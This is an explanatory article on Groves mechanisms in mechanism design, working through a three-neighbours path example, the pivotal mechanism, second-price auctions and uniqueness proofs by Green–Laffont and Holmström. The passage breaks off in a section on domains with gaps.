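# Groves mechanisms: truthful reporting and efficient decisions when valuations are private

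## What is the problem when only the participants know their own values?

A Groves mechanism is a procedure for making a group decision when each person knows only their own values for the possible outcomes. Members report their values, the procedure selects the outcome with the highest total reported value, and a payment formula ensures that nobody can gain by misreporting. The economist Theodore Groves published the general form in 1973. Edward Clarke had described a version for public goods in 1971, and the basic idea appears in William Vickrey's 1961 work.

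Groves mechanisms belong to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules to set for people who hold private information and act in their own interest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives the examples of farmers who must share the cost of a drainage system and adult siblings who must share the care of their parents. In each case, a person who admits to caring a lot about the outcome can expect a larger share of the burden. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1954 that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", and until about 1970 economists generally believed that this incentive ruled out an efficient supply of public goods.

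### The model and an example

A designer (whoever sets the rules and does not know the participants' values) has to choose one decision d from a set of possible decisions. There are n participants. Participant i has a valuation v_i, which assigns to each decision d the amount of money v_i(d) that it is worth to i; the amount is negative if i would pay to avoid d. The designer knows only the domain, the set of valuations that i could have. Participant i may also receive a transfer t_i, and a negative transfer is a payment by i. Utility is the plain sum of the two:

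u_i = v_i(d) + t_i

Under quasilinear utility, what a person would pay for a decision does not depend on how much money that person has. This is a fair approximation when the stakes are small but a poor one for people with tight budgets.

The efficient decision, d*, maximises v_1(d) + v_2(d) + ... + v_n(d). Transfers are not part of this sum because whatever one person pays, another receives.

Three neighbours, A, B and C, are deciding whether to build a shared path. It would cost 90, which they would split evenly at 30 each. The path is worth 80 to A, 10 to B and 20 to C. Net of cost shares, building is worth +50 to A, −20 to B and −10 to C, and not building is worth zero to everyone. The total from building is +20, so building is efficient. Including the cost in the valuations this way is standard. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, do the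 same with a project's cost per head, and note that one could instead add the government as an artificial participant whose valuation is minus the cost.

Building the path gives the largest sum, although two of the three neighbours lose by it. The usual defence of choosing the largest sum is that the winners could compensate the losers. If A paid 25 to B and 15 to C, A would end 10 ahead and the other two 5 ahead each, so everybody would prefer the path with those payments to no path. Under quasilinear utility, whenever a decision falls short of the maximum, some switch with suitable payments would make everyone better off. But maximising the sum does not require anybody to make the payments, and the sum ignores who gains. It counts a unit of money as equally important to everyone, and Green and Laffont state this as an assumption, that "agents have the same marginal utilities of income".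 If A is rich and B is poor, a loss of 20 to B may matter more than a gain of 50 to A, but the efficient decision is still to build.

### What happens if the designer just asks

The compensation above depends on knowing the figures −20 and −10, which only B and C know. The designer could ask each neighbour to write down a number between −1,000 and +1,000, and go ahead with the path if the numbers add up to more than zero.

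With no transfers, B should write −1,000. The total becomes 50 − 1,000 − 10 = −960, the path fails, and B avoids a loss of 20. For the same reason, C should write −1,000 and A should write +1,000. The reports then show only who is for or against the path, not how strongly.

Charging people according to their reports removes the incentive to exaggerate gains but creates an incentive to report values that are too low. Suppose that when the path goes ahead, each neighbour pays the gain they reported or receives the loss they reported. If A honestly writes +50, A pays 50 and is no better off than without the path. If the others are honest, A can write +31 instead. The total is then +1, so the neighbours still build, and A keeps 19. If A and C are honest, B can likewise write −39, which also leaves a total of +1, and collect 39 for a loss of 20. If both A and B do this, the total is 31 − 39 −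 10 = −18 and the neighbours lose a path that was worth building. A's low report can also stop the path on its own, because A has to guess how much the others object. If A guesses 25 and writes +26 against honest reports of −20 and −10, the total is −4 and the path fails.

Auctions have the same two problems. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* considers a single item that should go to whoever values it most. If the seller gives it free to the person who claims the highest value, everyone exaggerates. If the winner must pay the amount claimed, everyone understates their value, and the best amount to understate it by depends on other bids that they haven't seen.

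### Mechanisms and three standards of truthfulness

Each of these schemes is a mechanism, a rule that turns reports into a decision and transfers. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, describe a mechanism as a game with the players' preferences unspecified. The designer fixes the possible messages and the outcomes they lead to, and the participants' preferences complete the game.

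A dominant strategy is a report that is at least as good as any other, whatever the others report. A mechanism is truthful, or strategy-proof, if reporting one's true valuation is a dominant strategy for every participant. Write d(r) and t_i(r) for the decision and transfer that follow from the list of reports r, and r_−i for the reports of everyone except i. Truthfulness then means that

v_i(d(v_i, r_−i)) + t_i(v_i, r_−i) ≥ v_i(d(r_i, r_−i)) + t_i(r_i, r_−i)

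for every true valuation v_i, every alternative report r_i and every r_−i. The inequality is weak, so a lie may do equally well; it can never do better. The path without transfers shows that having a dominant strategy and being truthful are different things. Writing −1,000 is dominant for B there, and it is a lie.

Two weaker standards require truthful reporting to be best only when the other participants are also truthful. A mechanism is Bayesian truthful if truthful reporting is then best on average, given a participant's beliefs about the others. It is ex post truthful if truthful reporting is then best whatever information the others have.

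The argument for relaxing the dominant-strategy standard is that it is very demanding. In *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet object that it makes each firm in their model treat every possible revenue function of every other firm as if it were the true one, even though the firm may well have an idea of which are likely. But a designer who relaxes the standard needs to know more. In their model, the central agency knows every firm's beliefs about the others. Dasgupta and colleagues argue more generally that a planner can build a mechanism that relies on expected utility only by knowing the participants' subjective probabilities, whereas with dominant strategies the planner need assume little beyond basic self-interest.

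When each person's valuation depends only on that person's own information, ex post truthfulness is almost the same as dominant-strategy truthfulness. Nisan shows that the only difference comes from messages that no participant would ever send in equilibrium, and that removing them turns an ex post equilibrium into an equilibrium in dominant strategies. If every permitted report is a possible true valuation, there are no such messages and the two standards coincide. They differ when one person's value depends on what another person knows.

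### The revelation principle

Instead of asking the neighbours for their valuations, the designer could have them bid in rounds, or accept or refuse a series of offers. But by the revelation principle, any outcome that any mechanism achieves in dominant strategies can also be achieved by one that asks for valuations and makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy.

The proof starts with any mechanism, with any kind of message, whose rule g turns messages into a decision and transfers. Suppose that every participant has a dominant strategy, and let s_i(v_i) be the message that it prescribes to participant i with valuation v_i. In a second mechanism, participants report valuations, and the mechanism converts each report r_i into the message s_i(r_i) and applies g to the converted messages. Participant i, whose true valuation is v_i, cannot gain by reporting a false r_i, because s_i(v_i) does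 at least as well as s_i(r_i) in the original mechanism, whatever messages the others send. Truthful reporting is therefore dominant in the second mechanism and leads to the same decision and transfers as the dominant strategies in the original.

In the path example without transfers, anyone who gains from the path has a dominant strategy of reporting +1,000, and anyone who loses has a dominant strategy of reporting −1,000. The second mechanism therefore takes honest valuations, replaces each with +1,000 or −1,000 according to its sign, and builds the path if the total is positive. With three neighbours, this is a majority vote, so the outcome doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, even though the questionnaire appeared to weigh this.

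According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists independently extended it to equilibria in which participants act on their beliefs about one another. The same substitution works there, except that truthful reporting is best on average rather than in every case. The principle is used mainly to show that a goal is out of reach, because proving that no truthful mechanism can reach it proves that no procedure can.

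The principle guarantees that truth is a dominant strategy in the direct version, but not that it is the only one. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example in which two participants each choose among three messages, and whenever both play dominant strategies the result is acceptable. The direct version keeps only two messages for each, since each has only two possible preferences. Dropping the third message removes the situations in which a certain lie would have hurt the liar, so that lie becomes dominant too. If both participants tell it, they get an outcome that is worse for both than another available one. Dasgupta and colleagues are not much troubled by this, because the example needs participants who are indifferent between some outcomes, and a person who loses nothing by honesty may reasonably be expected to be honest. Readers who doubt that expectation have a reason to care whether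 truth is the only dominant strategy. Indirect procedures also have a practical advantage, since several rounds of bidding can take far less communication than a full report of everyone's valuation.

### Why money is needed

Majority voting is truthful and needs no transfers, but it makes the wrong decision about the path. B and C outvote A, so a project worth +20 in total does not happen. A truthful vote between two options can depend on which option each person prefers, but not on how strongly they prefer it.

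With three options, even truthful voting becomes hard to ensure. Suppose the neighbours choose between a paved path, a gravel path and no path. Each gives two points to their favourite and one to their second choice, and ties go to no path. A ranks paved over gravel over none, B ranks none over gravel over paved, and C ranks gravel over none over paved. If everyone votes honestly, gravel gets 4 points, none 3 and paved 2. If B instead ranks paved second and gravel last, all three options get 3 points, and the tie gives B their favourite, no path.

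A cleverer scoring rule would not help, because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Laffont and Maskin (1982) state it in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments* for rules that pick a single outcome for each set of preferences. If people may have any preferences at all and at least three outcomes can result, such a rule is truthful only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed participant always gets the outcome they like best. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a more general result that covers not only ballots but every procedure without an element of chance, whatever form its messages take.

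Nisan derives the result from Kenneth Arrow's theorem. Arrow showed that if a method merges individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, respects unanimity, and compares any two options only by how people rank those two, then it copies the ranking of a single person. A truthful rule that picks one winner can be used to build a group ranking, in which option a ranks above option b if a wins when both are moved to the top of everybody's list. Because the rule is truthful, these pairwise results form a ranking that meets Arrow's conditions. The group ranking therefore copies one person's ranking, and that person is also the dictator of the original rule, which always picks their favorite option.

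With transfers, an outcome is a decision together with a list of payments, so there are infinitely many outcomes, when three were already too many. The designer can still succeed because people's preferences over these outcomes are restricted. Everyone wants more money for themselves, and under quasilinear utility the amount of money a person would trade for a decision doesn't depend on how much they already have. B would accept the path for a payment of 20 whether B had just won 5 or lost 500. B's entire ranking of outcomes therefore follows from the single number −20.

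The linearity matters more here than the money. Dasgupta and colleagues studied an economy in which people exchange ordinary goods, allowing every selfish preference that satisfies the textbook conditions (people prefer more to less, and mixtures to extremes). People can compensate one another there too, but any truthful rule with efficient outcomes is dictatorial. The proof uses the fact that this domain is "rich", which roughly means that for any two suitably compatible preferences in it, it also contains one that matches the first around one outcome and the second around another.

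Quasilinear preferences do not blend in this way. On a graph with the size of a public project along the bottom and money up the side, a quasilinear person's indifference curves are vertical shifts of one another, so the vertical distance between any two is the same at every project size. Laffont and Maskin show that blending would require two curves to be closer together at one size than at another. The domain is therefore too narrow for the negative theorem to apply, which leaves open the possibility of a truthful rule that picks the efficient decision. Groves's rule does this by giving each participant a transfer equal to the others' total reported value of the decision, plus a term that the participant's own report cannot affect.

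## How does a Groves mechanism make truth the best report?

With no transfers, B writes −1,000 because B bears a loss from the path and has no share in A's gain. A designer can correct this by giving B a share in everyone else's gains and losses. If each participant's payoff equalled the decision's total value to the whole group, each would want the decision with the greatest total. The designer is looking for that same decision, so nobody would gain by misleading the designer.

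Participant i already receives v_i(d) from the decision itself. The rest of the total is what the decision is worth to the others, so the designer pays i that sum in money, as the others report it. A further amount that i's report cannot affect leaves i's best report unchanged, so the general form of the transfer is:

t_i(r) = Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d*(r)) + h_i(r_−i)

Here r_j is the valuation that participant j reports, d*(r) is the decision that maximizes the total reported valuation, and h_i can be any function of the others' reports. Each choice of the functions h_1, ..., h_n gives a different Groves mechanism. Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that only Groves mechanisms are both truthful and efficient when the domain of possible valuations is large enough.

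### The proof

Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proves truthfulness by comparing what the designer maximises with what the participant receives. Fix any reports r_−i by the others, honest or not. Suppose that i's true valuation is v_i, that i reports r_i, and that the designer therefore chooses d = d*(r_i, r_−i). Then:

1. i's payoff = v_i(d) + t_i
2. = v_i(d) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d) + h_i(r_−i)
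3. ≤ max over all d′ of [v_i(d′) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d′)] + h_i(r_−i)
4. = i's payoff from reporting v_i

Line 2 substitutes the Groves transfer. Line 3 holds because no decision can be worth more than the best one. Line 4 holds because the expression in square brackets is what the designer maximises when i reports v_i. An honest report therefore gives i the highest payoff of any report, given the others' reports.

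Line 1 of the proof assumes quasilinear utility, which means money adds to the valuation one for one. If 30 in cash mattered more to A when A was poor, A's payoff would no longer be the total that the designer maximises.

The argument uses private values in line 2, where i's report affects the transfer only by changing d. Suppose instead that only A knows whether the path will flood, and that flooding would make the path worth less to C. The designer would then have to work out C's value partly from A's report, and A could raise the transfer by claiming that the ground is dry.

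Line 4 requires the designer to maximise exactly. If the designer chooses a good but suboptimal decision, a false report may lead to a better one, and i would gain by sending it.

The proof does not use probabilities or beliefs, or assume that the others are honest. It works on every domain, however small, as long as a best decision exists.

### The neighbours with no extra term

The simplest Groves mechanism sets every h_i to zero. The three neighbours report their net values for the path, +50, −20 and −10, and the path goes ahead. A's transfer is the sum of B's and C's reports, −30, so A pays 30. B receives 50 − 10 = 40 and C receives 50 − 20 = 30. Each neighbour's payoff is 20, the total value of the path.

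B can no longer gain from writing −1,000. The other two reports add up to +40, so the path goes ahead if B writes anything above −40. B gets −20 + 40 = 20 if it goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't. A was tempted to report only +26 in the earlier scheme, but here that report would stop the path and A would lose 20 too. Green and Laffont check the general yes-or-no case in the same way. Overstating a value changes the decision only when the participant's true payoff from the project is zero or negative, and understating it changes the decision only when that payoff is zero or positive.

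Honest reporting is still best for A if someone else lies. Suppose B reports −45. The three reports then add up to −5, so the path is not built, even though the true values favor building it. A could get it built by reporting +60, but would then pay 55 for a path worth 50 to A, so A is better off without it.

In 1964, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a procedure with the same structure for finding out what an object is worth to its owner. Tideman and Plassmann (2016) describe it in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*. The owner names a value, and somebody draws an offer at random. If the offer is higher than the named value, the owner sells at the offer, and otherwise keeps the object. An owner who values the object at 60 but names 80 would miss a gain of 10 if the offer were 70. If the same owner named 50, they would sell at an offer of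 55 and lose 5.

Setting h_i to zero is expensive for the designer. For the neighbours' path, the designer pays out 40 + 30 and collects 30, a net cost of 40. In general, the net cost is n − 1 times the total value of the decision.

### The pivotal mechanism

The designer can recover this money through h_i, because h_i may depend on the others' reports in any way. The pivotal mechanism subtracts the largest total that the others could have had if the designer had ignored i's report:

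t_i(r) = Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d*(r)) − max over d of Σ_{j≠i} r_j(d)

The first term is what the others get from the chosen decision, and the second is the most that any decision could give them. The transfer is therefore never positive, and its size is the loss that i's report causes the others. A participant pays nothing unless their report changes the decision, in which case they are pivotal and usually pay.

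| | Value of path, net of cost share | Others' total with the path | Others' best total | Transfer | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +50 | −30 | 0 (no path) | −30 | +20 |
| B | −20 | +40 | +40 (path) | 0 | −20 |
| C | −10 | +30 | +30 (path) | 0 | −10 |

Only A changes the outcome. Without A, B and C would not build the path, and building it leaves them 30 worse off in total, so A pays a charge of 30 on top of its cost share of 30. The charge would still be 30 if the path were worth +500 to A, because it depends on the loss to B and C. A therefore has no reason to understate its value.

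We can also picture the mechanism as giving each neighbour a price list. A can have no path for nothing or the path for 30. B can have the path for nothing or stop it for 40, and C can stop it for 30. The others' reports set the prices on each neighbour's list, and the designer uses the neighbour's own report only to find which entry that neighbour prefers. Stopping the path is worth 20 to B and costs 40, so B lets it go ahead.

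A's payment of 30 has to leave the group, because if the designer divided it between B and C according to their reported losses, each would have a reason to exaggerate. B and C therefore end up worse off than without the path. Nobody pays more than their own reported gain, though. A pays 30 only because A's gain of 50 exceeds the others' loss of 30, and Tideman and Plassmann show that the same limit holds for any pivotal participant in a choice between two options.

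The mechanism works in the same way with three options. Suppose that the net values are as follows.

| | Paved path | Gravel path | No path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 | 0 |
| B | −30 | −20 | 0 |
| C | −15 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 30 | 0 |

Gravel is efficient. Without A, the best choice for B and C is no path, and gravel leaves them 15 worse off in total, so A pays 15. Without B, the others would still choose gravel, so B pays nothing. Without C, the others would choose the paved path, which is worth 30 to them, while gravel is worth 25, so C pays the difference of 5.

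In the earlier points vote, B got rid of the path by ranking gravel last. Here B could get the same result by reporting −70 for both kinds of path. But A and C would then lose the 50 that gravel is worth to them, so B would pay 50 to avoid a loss of 20.

### Each payoff is a marginal contribution

In the pivotal mechanism with honest reports, i's payoff is i's value for the chosen decision, plus the others' value for it, minus the others' best total. The first two terms add up to the greatest total for the whole group. So

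i's payoff = (greatest total with i) − (greatest total without i)

Economists call this difference i's marginal contribution. The greatest total from the original path is 20. Without A it is 0, without B 40 and without C 30, so the payoffs are 20 for A, −20 for B and −10 for C, as in the first table. With the three options, the payoffs are 30 for A, −20 for B and 0 for C.

A contribution can be negative because "without B" means only that the designer leaves B's valuation out of the sum. B still lives on the street and pays a share of the cost. The group's total would be larger if B were indifferent to the path.

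Since i cannot control the second term in the formula, i's payoff rises by 1 whenever i's report raises the true total by 1, provided the others are honest. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, state the general principle that people should pay for any loss their choices cause everyone else, and receive the value of any gain. According to Tideman and Plassmann, Vickrey applied it to traffic accidents in 1968. He argued that economic efficiency would be best served if everyone whose action led to an accident paid for all the damage to others that would not have happened without that action. They would pay regardless of fault and could not offset their own injuries against the payment. Vickrey added that the size of accident losses relative to people's means was an obstacle.

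### The second-price auction

An auction of one item is a group decision about who gets it. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 100, 70 and 40, and each places no value on somebody else getting it. The total value is greatest when the first bidder gets the painting.

The pivotal mechanism then sets the payments. Without the first bidder, the second would get the painting and the others' total value would be 70. With the first bidder, that total is 0, so the first bidder pays the difference, 70. The other two bidders don't change the outcome and pay nothing. The payoffs are 30, 0 and 0, which again equal the marginal contributions. Economists call this the second-price auction because the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

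A bidder who values the painting at 100 but bids 60 loses it to a bid of 70 and gives up a gain of 30. If the highest rival bid is 120 instead, a bid of 130 wins the painting at a price of 120, for a loss of 20. Tideman and Plassmann note that in both cases the bidder's loss from a false bid equals the group's loss when the painting goes to somebody who values it less.

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey arrived at this rule from the ordinary ascending auction, where bidding stops at about the second-highest value because only one interested bidder is left. Sealed bids give the same result if the winner pays the second-highest bid.

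Vickrey contrasted the second-price auction with the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. A bidder in a Dutch auction has to guess what the others will do. If all bidders draw their values from the same uniform distribution starting at zero, know this, and care only about their average gain, then with N bidders each should bid (N − 1)/N of their value. With three bidders, somebody who values the item at 90 should bid 60. In a second-price auction, the same person should bid 90, regardless of the number of rivals or any beliefs about them.

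### Vickrey's marketing agency

Vickrey's paper is best known for its auction, but its first section describes a more general mechanism. Abba Lerner had suggested that a state agency could correct markets with too few buyers or sellers by trading at the competitive price. Vickrey objected that the agency would have to learn this price from the traders, who would misreport supply and demand to move it in their favour.

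He therefore had the agency collect a full supply or demand schedule from every trader and work out the efficient trades. For a seller's nth unit, the agency would pay the price that would have held in the market if that seller had supplied only n units. In effect, the seller receives, for each unit, the corresponding price on the demand curve that remains after the other sellers have supplied theirs.

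In a small market of this kind, seller P can make one unit at a cost of 2 and a second at 4. Seller Q can make one unit at 3, and seller R one at 6. Four buyers want one unit each and value it at 10, 9, 7 and 5. In the efficient trades, P sells two units and Q sells one, to the first three buyers. Any single price between 5 and 6 would produce these trades.

If P had offered only one unit, R would also have sold, at a price of up to 7. With both of P's units on the market, the price could be at most 6. The agency therefore pays P 7 + 6 = 13 and, by the same reasoning, pays Q 6. If P claimed that its second unit cost 7, the agency would buy from R instead, and P would miss the chance to sell a unit for 6 that costs 4 to make.

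The pivotal mechanism also gives a payment of 13. The total value to everyone except P is 26 − 3 = 23 with P's two units and 19 − 9 = 10 without P. P receives the difference of 13 because P's presence benefits the others.

Each of the three buyers pays 5, because the unit would have been worth 5 to the fourth buyer. The agency takes in 15 and pays out 19. Vickrey saw this deficit as the scheme's basic drawback, since raising public money has its own costs. He looked for cheaper versions, but they all seemed either to need outside knowledge of the competitive price or to bring back the incentive to misreport.

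Vickrey also saw that the scheme favours large firms. P gets 6.5 per unit and Q gets 6. If P and Q merged, the agency would pay 9 + 7 + 6 = 22 for the same three units, instead of 19. He doubted that carrying out the scheme in full could ever be justified, and turned to auctions, which looked more promising.

### Clarke's public goods

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, applied the idea to goods that everybody shares. Before anyone reports, an authority such as a court assigns each person a price so that the prices add up to the cost of one more unit. People then report how much they would pay for each successive unit. The authority supplies the quantity at which these amounts add up to the cost of one more unit.

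Each person's bill has two parts. The fixed charge is the assigned price times the quantity the group would have chosen if this person had reported a value equal to that price. The variable charge applies to each unit between that quantity and the actual one. The person pays the part of the unit's cost that the others' reported values don't cover, or gets that amount back if the actual quantity is smaller.

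For the path, each neighbour's assigned price is their cost share of 30. Before subtracting these shares, the path is worth 80 to A, 10 to B and 20 to C. If A reported only 30, the total would be 60, short of the cost of 90, and the path would not be built. A's fixed charge is therefore zero. The others' reports leave 90 − 10 − 20 = 60 of the cost uncovered, and A pays this as the variable charge. If B reported 30, the total would be 130 and the path would still be built, so B pays a fixed charge of 30 and no variable charge. C's charges are the same as B's. Each neighbour's total charge equals their cost share plus their pivotal payment from before.

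Clarke argued that people should report honestly because they cannot change their own fixed charge, and the others' reports determine the price of each further unit. People do best to accept units as long as they value each one above its price, and reporting their true values ensures this. Since this holds whatever the others report, nobody can gain by bluffing to influence them either. Clarke assumed that a person's demand for the public good does not depend on income, and at first also that participants make no side deals.

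A truthful report can be the best one and still bring very little benefit. In the neighbours' example, A gets the same result from any report above +30. A lie hurts the person who tells it only if it changes the decision, and Green and Laffont point out that any one report is less likely to change the decision as the population grows.

Clarke accepted that in a large group almost nobody has a reason to spend time working out what a public good is worth to them. He expected most people to report nothing and pay the assigned price for the assigned quantity, just as many people don't vote. Those with unusual tastes might join groups that estimate their members' values and report on their behalf.

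### Groves's managers

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) is about large organisations. The head of a conglomerate, for example, makes decisions that affect all its divisions, such as how to share out a scarce resource, but only each division's manager knows that division's circumstances. Managers who care only about their own division's profit may gain by sending the head false information.

Groves first considered two familiar ways for a firm to pay its managers. It can pay a wage to those who make the right decision and dismiss the rest, but then the head of the firm has to know what the right decision was. Or it can give each manager a share of total profit. This takes much less information, but one manager's bad decision lowers everybody's pay.

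In Groves's own scheme, each division keeps its profit and also receives the profit that the head expects the other divisions to make, minus a constant. The head calculates this expected profit from the managers' messages, assuming that the messages are accurate and that everyone will then act in the organisation's interest. Groves compared the constant to the price of a franchise. The head needs no information beyond the messages, not even about how good they are.

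Groves proved that following the best plan for the organisation is each manager's best choice if the others follow it too. This is a Nash equilibrium, a weaker result than dominance. He also assumed that what one manager observes gives no information about another's circumstances. Otherwise a manager might learn more from a colleague's message, passed on by the head, than the head had learned from it.

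*Incentives and public inputs* (Groves and Loeb, 1975) made truthful reporting a dominant strategy. In its model, a central agency buys an input that several firms share, and knows only the revenue each firm says it would earn from each quantity. In d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's account of the rule, each firm receives the others' reported revenues, minus the whole cost of the input and a further term. Since the firm also earns its own revenue, its payoff is the group's profit minus the further term, which its report cannot affect.

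D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call the result a Nash equilibrium, but it amounts to dominance because truthful reporting must be best against every revenue function the others could report. Holmström credits the dominance proof to Groves and Loeb and adds that Clarke had already proved dominance for the case where a single number describes each person's valuation.

The difference between a dominant strategy and a Nash equilibrium matters when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose a firm's three divisions, A, B and C, would make profits of +50, −20 and −10 from a project, and each receives a third of the firm's total profit. C mistakenly reports −40, so the reports add up to −10 and the project is rejected. If A knows about the mistake, it gains by reporting +70, because the project then goes ahead and A gets a third of 20. With a Groves transfer based on the reports, the same lie would make A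 pay 60 for a project worth 50 to it, so A does better to report honestly. According to Cohen and Loeb (1984), in *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, when managers don't mind effort, truth is a dominant strategy under the Groves scheme but only a Nash equilibrium under profit sharing.

Historians disagree about when the idea became general. The 1973 paper allows a constant for each manager, while the modern form allows any function of the others' reports. Tideman and Plassmann date the full family to a 1976 paper by Groves. They also report that until 1975 the economists who knew Clarke's work did not know Groves and Loeb's, and vice versa. Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, whose initials form the name VCG, started from different problems.

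### A Soviet parallel

A separate line of work began in Moscow in 1969, when Vladimir Burkov of the Institute of Control Sciences introduced the theory of active systems. It dealt with organisations in which a central body sets plans for subordinates who know more than it does. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), a survey by a leading member of the same school, describes Burkov's "fair play principle", under which the central body gives each subordinate the plan that would be best for them if their report were true. Subordinates then have no reason to distort their reports.

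In 1985 Burkov and Enaleev proved that truth is a dominant strategy exactly when each subordinate gets the best item, according to their report, from a menu that the report cannot change. The neighbours' price lists are menus of this kind, with money as part of every item. According to Novikov, the two schools did not cite each other in the early years, and the Soviet work paid less attention to problems where money can change hands. The Soviet work therefore parallels the reasoning behind truthful reports, not the Groves transfer itself.

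## Are there other mechanisms that are both truthful and efficient?

For the neighbours' path, the Groves mechanism with no extra term costs the designer 40, and the pivotal mechanism takes 30 out of the group. A designer who dislikes both could try other choices of h_i, or look for a truthful and efficient mechanism that doesn't have the Groves form. Green and Laffont's 1977 theorem shows that no such non-Groves mechanism exists if participants can have any valuations at all.

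### Green and Laffont's proof

Take any truthful and efficient mechanism and fix the reports of everyone except participant i. Write R(d) for the others' total reported value of decision d. We want to show that when the mechanism chooses d, i's transfer equals R(d) plus a number that i's report cannot affect.

Suppose that two of i's possible reports lead to the same decision, but the first brings a transfer of 10 and the second a transfer of 15. If the first report is true, i gains 5 by sending the second instead. So in a truthful mechanism, i's report can affect the transfer only by changing the decision. Each decision has a single transfer, t_i(d), as in the neighbours' price lists.

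The differences between these transfers must also match the differences in R. In the path example, B and C's reports add up to −30 if the neighbours build the path and 0 if they don't. Suppose the designer charges A 40 for the path and it is worth +35 to A. Building is efficient, but A would lose 5 and so reports zero to stop it. If the charge is 25 and the path is worth +28 to A, building is inefficient, but A can report +31 and gain 3. Only a charge of 30 gives A no reason to lie, whatever A's value.

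The general argument builds a valuation that would gain from a lie. Suppose that for two decisions d and e

t_i(d) − t_i(e) = R(d) − R(e) + g, with g > 0

so that the mechanism is too generous to d by an amount g. Now consider a participant i whose true valuation is

- v_i(e) = −R(e) + g/2
- v_i(d) = −R(d)
- v_i(c) = −R(c) − 1 for every other decision c

The group's total is g/2 for e, 0 for d and −1 for any other decision, so e is efficient. If i reports honestly, i's payoff is −R(e) + g/2 + t_i(e). If i sends a report that leads to d, the payoff is −R(d) + t_i(d), which is higher by g/2, so the mechanism is not truthful. If g is negative, the same argument works with d and e exchanged. So in a truthful and efficient mechanism, t_i(d) − R(d) must be the same number for every decision d. That number can depend only on the others' reports, so it is h_i(r_−i), and the mechanism is a Groves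 mechanism.

With the three kinds of path, the others' totals for A were −45 for paved, −15 for gravel and 0 for no path, so the pivotal mechanism charges A 45 for paved and 15 for gravel. Suppose the designer cuts the price of the paved path to 35, which makes g equal to 10. The recipe then gives a case where A values the paved path at 45, gravel at 20 and no path at −1. Gravel is efficient, with a total of 5. If A reports honestly, A gets gravel for 15, a net value of 5, but by exaggerating the value of the paved path, A can get it for 35, a net value of 10.

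This proof relies on a strong assumption, that somebody could really have the invented valuation for every pair of decisions and every set of reports by the others. If the group is choosing the size of a park, for example, the invented person especially values exactly 2 hectares and exactly 3 hectares, but not 2.01. If the designer knows that nobody is like this, they can leave such people out of the domain. There are then fewer people to deter from lying, so more mechanisms might be truthful.

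Economists therefore tried to prove the result for smaller domains. According to *The Uniqueness of Dynamic Groves Mechanisms on Restricted Domains* (Yoon, 2021), Green and Laffont also proved a version for continuous valuations, which may still have very sharp peaks, and Walker proved uniqueness in 1978 for concave valuations, where each extra hectare is worth no more than the one before.

### Holmström's theorem

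Holmström found a condition that covers these cases together. It concerns whether one valuation can change gradually into another without leaving the domain. A domain is smoothly connected if, for any two valuations v and v′ in it, there is a family of valuations v(d; y), with y running from 0 to 1, such that

- the family starts at v, ends at v′ and stays inside the domain
- for every decision d, the value v(d; y) has a derivative with respect to y
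- the size of that derivative never exceeds some fixed bound K

If every participant's domain is smoothly connected, only Groves mechanisms are both truthful and efficient.

The proof rests on the lemma that if two transfer rules accompany the same decisions and both make truth the best report, the difference between them is constant along such a path. Let one be the rule of the mechanism in question and the other the simplest Groves transfer, R(d). Fix the others' reports, and let d(y) be the efficient decision when i's valuation is v(·; y). Let U(y) be i's honest payoff in the mechanism, and W(y) the greatest total for the group. Then U(y) − W(y) is i's transfer minus R(d(y)), so we need to show that U(y) − W(y) is constant.

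1. U and W cannot jump. If y changes a little, the payoff from any given report changes by at most K times as much, so the payoff from the best report does too. The same holds for the greatest total.
2. A participant at another point x on the path could send the report that belongs to y, and would get v(d(y); x) + t_i(y). Honesty must be at least as good, so U(x) is never below this amount, and the two are equal at x = y. Two smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope where they touch. The slope of U at y is therefore the rate at which i's value for d(y) changes, with the decision held fixed.
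3. W has the same slope, because the greatest total at x is never below the total from d(y), and the two are equal at x = y.
4. U − W therefore has a slope of zero at almost every y. Since its rate of change is also bounded, it is constant.

For example, suppose that in an auction of one item a rival has reported 5, and i's value could be any number from 2 to 10. Below 5, i loses, and a slightly higher value would not change i's payoff. Above 5, i wins, and each extra unit of value adds one unit to the payoff. Since the payoff cannot jump at 5, i must pay exactly 5 more when winning than when losing.

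The most useful case is a convex domain, which contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The straight line (1 − y)v + yv′ then connects v to v′ within the domain, and the value of d changes along it at the constant rate v′(d) − v(d). This rate is bounded if the valuations are bounded. An average of two concave valuations is concave, so Walker's result follows. The same reasoning applies to continuous valuations.

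A domain can also be smoothly connected without being convex. Suppose a bidder wants only one of two items, A or B, and could value it at any amount from zero up. The average of a valuation that wants only A and one that wants only B would want both items, so it lies outside the domain. But the domain contains a path between the two valuations, in which the value of A falls gradually to zero and the value of B then rises from zero. The path is smooth if the change slows to a stop at the turning point, so the theorem applies.

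### Domains with gaps

Now suppose the auctioneer knows that i values the item at either 2 or 10. The rival has again reported 5, and a losing bidder pays nothing. Efficiency requires i to win with a value of 10 and lose with a value of 2.

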